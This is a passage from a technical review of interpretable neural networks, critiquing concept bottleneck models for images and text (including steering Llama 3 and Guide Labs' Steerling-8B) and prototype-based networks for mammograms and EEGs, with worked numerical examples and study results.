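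Short explanations are still valuable because people usually see only a few concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's changed, as expected, since that model was already limited to an average of five weights per species. Checking VLG-CBM's choice among all 200 species still involves about 1,000 weights, similar to PIP-Net's final step.

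### Labels from a machine and labels from people

Another problem is that VLG-CBM's training labels encourage leakage. The detector looks only for the concepts that the language model proposed for the image's own class. If the list for cardinal includes "red breast" and the list for scarlet tanager does not, every tanager photograph is labelled as lacking a red breast, even when the breast is visibly red. To predict these labels correctly, the network has to recognise the species first.

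Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with the human ones in CUB. The detector found 97% of the attributes that people had recorded (its recall), but only 72% of its detections matched a recorded attribute (its precision). Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 99% to 87% and left precision almost unchanged. The discarded detections were right about as often as those kept, so the detector's confidence was little help in finding mistakes. The group considers the effect of false detections minimal, partly because VLG-CBM is accurate, but the random concepts show that accuracy is weak evidence for this.

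People rate label-free concepts moderately well. Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten highest-scoring images for each ImageNet concept, and the workers rated the match between name and images at 3.91 out of 5 on average. Units of an ordinary network, with descriptions added afterwards by CLIP, got 3.65. The workers saw only the strongest matches, so a concept could be rated well and still have the wrong score for a typical photograph.

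In medicine, where CLIP may lack the necessary knowledge, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend methods that use human labels when they exist. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar label-free approach to chest X-rays that have no concept labels, using GPT-4o for the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images for the scores. It splits each concept's scores into two clusters, one for yes and one for no, so it always marks some X-rays as showing the concept, even if none of them does. For proteins, *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) rejects the label-free approach on the grounds that it makes concept predictions less reliable and that no good general model exists to supply them.

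Machine-made labels can also change how a good result should be interpreted. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) classifies news articles from an abstract and a photograph. A language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, proposes the concepts. CLIP scores the photograph for each concept, a sentence encoder scores the text, and the sum is the concept's target. An article that scores 0.6 for the text and 0.1 for the photograph gets the same target as one that scores 0.35 for each, so the user cannot see how much of the evidence came from each source.

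Their first version reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for CLIP without a bottleneck. To reduce leakage, they added a loss that penalises any difference between the information that the predicted and target scores give about the class. They also replaced the final linear layer with one that passes each concept score through its own learned curve and adds the results. A single weight no longer describes a concept's effect, but a user can still plot every curve.

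Moreau and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage than the alternatives they tested. But they measure detection by agreement with machine-generated targets, not with an expert. If CLIP gives "stadium" a high score for every sports photograph, including those taken in a swimming pool, the network's detection score improves when it repeats the mistake, and the extra information about the class does not count as leakage.

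### Concepts for text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the label-free method to language models. Its text classifiers use between 208 and 476 concepts, which ChatGPT proposed class by class. A sentence encoder measures how similar each text is to each concept, and a concept layer learns to predict these similarities. The network then sets negative concept scores to zero and passes the rest to a sparse linear layer.

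Before training, Sun and colleagues correct the concept targets by setting them to zero for any concept that ChatGPT proposed for a class other than the text's own. On Yelp reviews, this raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The correction removes some of the sentence encoder's errors, but it also adds class information to the concept labels, much as VLG-CBM's detector does. For example, a negative review that praises the food gets a target of zero for "amazing flavors". Some of the extra accuracy may therefore be leakage.

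In one example, the classifier gave a negative rating to a review that praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. After the researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from the model, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" outweighed the remaining concepts and the rating became positive. The same change turned 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. Another language model found a complaint about price in 79% of them, so "overpriced" had apparently counted against the other fifth or so even though they didn't complain about price.

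### Steering a text generator

A classifier can do well with a few hundred concepts, but a text generator also needs grammar, facts and the sentence so far. Sun and colleagues therefore placed a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer in Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. The final linear layer uses the outputs of both to compute a logit for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

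As with residual variables, the network might rely on the unnamed layer and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, a small linear classifier learns during training to predict the concept from the unnamed layer's output, while the unnamed layer learns to produce outputs that keep those predictions no better than chance. This removes the concept information that a linear classifier can detect, but a more complex classifier might still recover some.

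In the main experiments, the concepts were the class labels of each dataset, such as "sports" and "business" for news. To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, then used another classifier to check whether the generated text belonged to the right class. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under an unmodified Llama 3. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

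| | SST2 (film reviews) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Right class, without the guessing classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Right class, with the guessing classifier | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity, with the guessing classifier | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

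The guessing classifier clearly makes steering work better. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, although 52% with four classes is about twice the chance rate. They also call the perplexities similar, because text that isn't fluent reaches about 500. The steered reviews are much more fluent than that, but a perplexity of 13.0 compared with 6.6 on Yelp suggests some loss of fluency.

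Changing a concept does not always change the text in the intended way. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) built a related generator that represents each attribute of a review, such as sentiment or tense, with 32 numbers and feeds them into every layer of a language model. Small classifiers inside the network predict the attributes from these numbers. To request particular attributes, they searched for numbers that the classifiers would label with those attributes. They found such numbers, but the generated text had the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 42.5% by chance. The text also tended to repeat itself or stop resembling a review.

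The chosen numbers were three to seven times as far from the training data as numbers that worked. Using predicted averages for real reviews with the requested attributes instead raised accuracy to 55–76%, even for a combination missing from the training data. This shows that a network's own concept readings can indicate that a change worked even when the text lacks the requested attributes, but it does not test Sun and colleagues' models, in which each concept is a single score that goes straight to the final layer.

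### Reading the next word

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so with four news concepts, Sun and colleagues' final layer has about half a million possible concept weights. They apply the elastic net to these weights but not to those of the unnamed layer, where each unit adds another 128,000 weights.

Suppose the text so far is "The goalkeeper", and the "sports" concept is active. With invented numbers, three candidates for the next word might get these contributions:

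| Next word | From "sports" | From the unnamed layer | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| saved | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| scored | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| resigned | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The concept explains 1.5 of the 2.5 points by which "saved" leads "resigned". It explains none of the lead over "scored", because on its own it would put "scored" ahead. A user can learn from the concept scores why the model ranks sports words highly, but not why it ranks "saved" above "scored".

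In this design, if the text continues "The goalkeeper saved the" and the concept scores stay the same, the concepts add exactly the same amounts to all 128,000 logits as before. Only the unnamed layer can then shift the prediction from a verb to a noun. The concepts therefore reliably explain how steering shifts the vocabulary as a whole, but they explain the predictions of most individual words very incompletely.

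### Steerling-8B

More concepts could narrow the gap. Guide Labs announced *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with eight billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company calls it the first able to trace any token it generates to the input, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The company also says that the model performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that it allows control over concepts without retraining.

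Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Other descriptions make this constraint sound less strict. According to *Steerling-8B Demo*, the model splits its internal state into known and unknown concepts, and Guide Labs' software page lists a small correction term that makes the reconstruction of that state more faithful. If the known concepts, unknown concepts and correction together reproduce the original state, the split alone does not restrict what the model can use. How much of a prediction a person can interpret then depends on how much of it comes from reliably named concepts.

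Some of the unknown concepts may be easy to name afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including one for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) claims that capability and interpretability both improve as computing power increases across three orders of magnitude.

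All of these results come from the developer. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the internal units to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts do not cause its decisions. The post gives no measurements to support this objection. Steering experiments could partly answer it by showing that amplifying a concept changes the text, but they would not show how much the concept contributes to an ordinary sentence. To measure that, a tester would have to add up the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the correction term separately over many unsteered predictions. Guide Labs has released the trained model but not the training code, so outsiders can attempt this test but cannot easily repeat the comparison across scales.

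## Mammograms and EEGs read by cases and concepts together

Radiologists describe breast masses with a standard list of terms, so a network for mammograms can use these terms as its concepts and doesn't need a language model to propose them. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used one of the terms, the margin of a mass, in *IAIA-BL*. Their network scores the type of margin by comparing parts of a mammogram with prototypes, which are parts of earlier mammograms, then uses the scores to predict whether the mass is malignant. A radiologist can check each margin score by looking at the prototypes behind it, which an ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't provide.

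The margin is the edge of the mass. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has thin spikes, which are a typical sign of cancer.

Barnett and colleagues wanted their network to give reasons as well as a probability because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being malignant. A patient given 5% and a patient given 95% would therefore get the same recommendation. A radiologist who can see what the number is based on has at least some grounds for accepting or overruling it.

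### Annotations on 30 images

The group had 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. They left out 41 masses with a rare type of margin and 579 whose margins were obscured, since an obscured margin is weak evidence about malignancy and usually leads to further imaging. This left 516 images, 78 of them for testing. The exclusions make the network's task easier than a radiologist's, because more than half of the original masses fall outside its three types.

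An ordinary ProtoPNet trained on these mammograms reached high validation accuracy, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. With so few images, a network can easily learn accidental differences between the classes. To prevent this, a radiologist marked the margin on 30 of the images, about 6%. Every image also had a rectangle around the mass.

Training adds a loss for responses in the wrong place. Let Aⱼ be the map of prototype j's similarity scores across an annotated image, and let m be a mask that is 0 inside the marked region and 1 everywhere else. The loss for that image is

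Σ ‖m ⊙ Aⱼ‖ over the prototypes of its own margin type + Σ ‖Aⱼ‖ over all other prototypes

where ⊙ multiplies the mask and the map pixel by pixel, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a prototype scores 3 on the marked margin and 2, 1 and 0 in three regions outside it. If it belongs to the image's own type, its loss is √(4 + 1) = 2.24, because the mask removes the 3. If it belongs to another type, its loss is √(9 + 4 + 1) = 3.74, because it should not respond anywhere in the image.

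For images without detailed marks, the rectangle is used as the marked region. Each training step combines 75 of these images with 10 that have detailed marks. A hospital could probably manage this labeling, since a rectangle takes seconds to draw and only a few images need an expert's tracing.

### From similarity to margin to malignancy

IAIA-BL uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula, but on a finer grid of 14 by 14 latent patches. It also averages each prototype's nine highest scores instead of keeping only the highest, because a margin runs all the way around a mass. After removing duplicates, Barnett and colleagues kept 11 prototypes, four each for circumscribed and spiculated margins and three for indistinct ones.

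The final step has two stages. A linear layer with 33 weights turns the 11 similarity scores into a score for each margin type. A second layer then computes

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

and the probability of malignancy is σ((malignancy score − 155)/100), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in NN-kNN.

The weights in the first layer start at 1 between a prototype and its own margin type and −1 between it and the other types, and training then adjusts them. Using the starting weights and invented similarity scores, the calculation for one mass looks like this:

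| Margin type | Total similarity to its prototypes | Margin score | Weight | Added to malignancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 12 | 12 − 3 − 2 = 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Indistinct | 3 | 3 − 12 − 2 = −11 | −10 | 110 |
| Circumscribed | 2 | 2 − 12 − 3 = −13 | −16 | 208 |
| Total | | | | 360 |

The probability of malignancy is σ(2.05), or 89%. Although the mass clearly looks spiculated, the spiculated score contributes only 42 of the 360 points. Most of the rest comes from the low circumscribed score, so a user who reads only the second stage would conclude that the network had mainly ruled out a smooth edge.

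Both stages are linear, so a user can multiply their weights to see how much each match changes the malignancy score. With the starting weights, each point of similarity to a spiculated prototype adds 16 + 10 + 6 = 32 to the score, while a point for a circumscribed prototype subtracts 12 and a point for an indistinct one changes nothing. This is a better summary of the prediction because it shows that the 12 points of spiculated similarity account for nearly all of it. If the mass had instead scored 12 for circumscribed and 2 for spiculated, its probability of malignancy would be 9%, still high enough for a biopsy.

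Barnett and colleagues fit the second layer only after all other training, so the malignancy labels cannot influence the margin scores. Some leakage through the margin scores is still possible, as in Koh and colleagues' sequential training.

### Looking in the right place

The table compares IAIA-BL with a ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, the kind of ordinary network that IAIA-BL uses as its encoder. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For the last two rows, the group took the 5% of pixels where a prototype responds most strongly and measured the share that lies in the right region. They used two heat-map methods for VGG-16.

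| Measure on test images | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Malignancy (AUROC) | 0.84 | | 0.87 |
| Response on the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% or 53% |
| Response on the relevant part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% or 24% |

IAIA-BL identified the right margin type for 83% of the masses. Its margin AUROC matches VGG-16's, even though Barnett and colleagues favoured VGG-16 by keeping the version with the best test accuracy. Relying only on the margin scores seems to make malignancy predictions slightly worse. But that test had only 75 masses, and the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL is 0.74 to 0.94, so the true difference could be in either direction.

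Radiologists who estimated the probability of malignancy for the same masses reached 0.91. They had more information than the network, but they worked on ordinary monitors and do not normally give such estimates.

The clearest result is that the share of the response falling on the mass nearly doubled compared with ProtoPNet. Some increase was likely because the loss rewards it, but the network had not seen these test images. The rectangles probably contributed more to this increase than the 30 detailed annotations, which matter more for the last row. The result in that row is modest, since more than half of the strongest response still falls outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant. Each latent patch corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square, which is coarse for a thin edge. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) introduces a version with prototypes at several scales to capture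 finer details.

Barnett and colleagues also report that the network agreed with their radiologist's margin labels more closely than radiologists in earlier studies agreed with each other. This comparison favors the network, because the same radiologist had labelled its training images, so it could learn her labelling habits.

One of the network's mistakes shows how the explanation could help. The network classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its maps highlighted only the smooth upper part of the edge. A radiologist who saw spikes along the lower part would know that the network had missed them.

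A network can also misclassify a mass while using the relevant part of the image. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested IAIA-BL on 425 mammograms from the company iCAD and 104 from Emory University. Like the ordinary networks, it classified margins less well than on the Duke images, though its responses stayed on the relevant parts of the masses. Its malignancy predictions worsened less, and the drop was within the margin of error. A highlighted margin therefore shows that the network used relevant evidence, but a radiologist still has to judge whether it classified the margin correctly.

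### EEG patterns with and without help

Barnett and colleagues did not test whether IAIA-BL helps radiologists make decisions. Part of the same group ran such a test in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) for ProtoPMed-EEG, a system that classifies recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEGs). Intensive care units use these recordings to watch for seizures and four other potentially harmful patterns, but few people are trained to read EEGs.

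The system compares whole 50-second recordings and has no named concepts. Its encoder turns each recording into 1,275 numbers, and a recording's similarity to a prototype is 64 times the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers. The 45 prototypes are all real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. Thirty each represent one of the six classes (seizure, the four patterns and "other"). The other 15 each represent a pair of classes, with a starting weight of 1 for both, because many recordings fall between two patterns. Two experts labelling the same recording agreed only 52% of the time on average.

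The training and test data comprise 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients. The system's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the ordinary network that supplied its starting encoder. Barnett and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but when they resampled the data by patient, which accounts for the similarity between one patient's recordings, their system outperformed SPaRCNet in only 77% of the samples. SPaRCNet was also designed for ten-second recordings, so some of the gain may come from the longer input. On 1,500 recordings from another hospital, the system's AUROC was 0.85.

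In the study with clinicians, eight participants each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, but no EEG experts. Participants were randomly assigned to get help in the first or second session, and they received no feedback on their performance. When the system helped, the screen showed one similar prototype next to the recording and a bar chart of the probabilities for the six classes.

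Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it. All eight participants improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Practice does not explain the improvement, because the three people who had help first, and so had more practice when they worked alone, still did 20 points better with help on average. The five who had help second did 27 points better with it on average.

This is good evidence that the system helps non-experts label recordings, at least clear ones, since Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed. But it does not show that the prototypes help. Participants always saw the prototype and the probabilities together, so they could have ignored the prototype and picked the tallest bar. An ordinary network with the same bar chart might have helped them just as much. The study needed a third condition with only the probabilities to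 separate the two effects.

The other results are inconclusive. Participants took 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without. They may have spent the extra time studying the prototype, but the times without help varied enormously. One participant wrote that the probabilities were useful, and another that the system was worst at finding comparable EEGs. The screen also left out the similarity scores and weights that the full interface shows, so the study did not test whether clinicians can follow the system's arithmetic.

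Barnett and colleagues suggest using the system for training. All seven people who answered a survey felt they had improved after the stage with help, but the accuracy results give little support for that. Those who had help first scored 49% without it two weeks later, compared with 46% for those who had not yet seen the system. With three people in one group and five in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

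### Judging a match is not making a diagnosis

Some newer medical studies evaluate similarity judgments rather than diagnostic decisions. The system in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) explains its classification of an EEG by showing the five most similar samples, much as k-NN would. Five physicians ranked candidate EEGs by their similarity to each of 100 inputs, but were not asked to make diagnoses. Their rankings test whether the system's measure of similarity agrees with expert judgment, which matters for any case-based explanation.

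*ProtoSSL* (2026) adapts Davoodi and colleagues' questions about birds, cars and pets to electrocardiograms. Participants judged whether each prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the test recording. They already knew the predicted diagnosis, so a convincing match could make them more confident in a wrong answer, and their ratings would not measure this effect.

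Studies of other explainable systems have measured decisions in different ways. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes one study that compared lung specialists' diagnoses with a reference diagnosis and found that explainable AI improved them. Another counted how often people were right to agree or disagree with the AI's predictions. The second measure is more informative about explanations, because someone who copies every prediction gets no credit for the wrong ones.

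*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes the experiment that the EEG study lacked. Clinicians would receive the same cases and predictions, but would be randomly shown either a risk score alone or the score with a group of similar patients and their outcomes. The study would measure clinicians' confidence, the quality of their decisions, and whether they refer or defer cases appropriately. Because the predictions are the same in both groups, any difference would have to come from seeing the similar patients. Under the paper's criteria, its hypothesis would be refuted if the similar patients made no measurable difference or led to worse referrals.

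### The nearest class in concept space

IAIA-BL uses cases as evidence for concepts. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) do the reverse in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*. Their network first predicts a score between 0 and 1 for every concept, then compares the whole list of scores with one stored prototype per class. Each prototype is a list of ones and zeros that says which concepts the class should have. The distance to a class is

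d = Σ |predicted score − prototype value|

over all the concepts, and the network predicts the class with the smallest distance.

Here is an example for a photograph of a skin lesion, with three concepts that dermatologists use and invented numbers:

| Concept | Predicted score | Melanoma prototype | Difference | Mole prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
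| Streaks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Distance | | | 1.1 | | 1.3 |

The network predicts melanoma. A dermatologist can see that the veil is the reason and that the streaks were a poor match. If the dermatologist finds no streaks and sets that score to 0, the distances become 1.5 and 0.9, and the prediction changes to mole.

This is the 1-NN rule over class descriptions that a concept bottleneck's linear layer can learn, but this model always uses it, and each term in the distance corresponds to a named concept. The pigment network concept adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out, so only the concepts on which two prototypes differ affect the choice between them. Each of these favours melanoma if its score is above 0.5 and mole if it is below. If all the scores were 0 or 1, the class that matched more of these differing concepts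 would win.

Zhang and colleagues point out that logistic regression, which puts a learned linear layer before the softmax, can miss interactions between concepts. Their own final step is also linear, with a weight of 1 or −1 for every concept, so it cannot represent interactions either. Its advantage is that a person can read its weights as a list of expected concepts.

That list does not always describe a typical member of the class. Training minimises an image's distance to the prototype of its own class minus its average distance to the other prototypes. Suppose the score for "crest" averages 0.3 for one bird species and 0.05 for the rest. With classes of equal size, giving the species a 1 for "crest" contributes 0.7 − 0.95 = −0.25 to this difference, and giving it a 0 contributes 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Training therefore favours the 1, which gives the lower value, even though most photographs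 of the species show no crest. A penalty on the number of ones prevents this only if it outweighs the gain.

The restriction to ones and zeros costs surprisingly little accuracy:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Logistic regression | Nearest class prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 312 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 5 | 7 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| RIVAL10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 18 | 99.2% | 99.0% |

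Both methods received the same concept scores, so the comparison tests only the final step. On CUB, replacing 62,400 learned weights with the same number of yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by half a point.

The prototypes were also more robust when Zhang and colleagues moved as many as half of the concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5. No concept can have an unusually large weight, so a few errors rarely change the prediction. For the same reason, correcting a wrong prediction took slightly more interventions than with logistic regression. As in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, these corrections required knowing the right class.

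The network can also use this distance to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues measured how far images in a separate calibration set were from their own class's prototype, and set a cutoff that included 95% of them. For a new image, the network lists every class whose prototype is within the cutoff, and rejects the image if there are none. If new images resemble the calibration images, the list should contain the right class at least 95% of the time.

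On CUB, the network rejected 53% of the test photographs, compared with 30% for logistic regression. The reported accuracy of 95% can therefore apply only to the photographs it accepted, so fewer than half of all photographs got a list that included the right species. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy was much lower on CUB's test photographs than on its training photographs, which suggests that the concept scores were less reliable on new images than expected when the threshold was set. Rejecting doubtful images is safer than guessing, but a birdwatcher would have to identify about half the birds without help.
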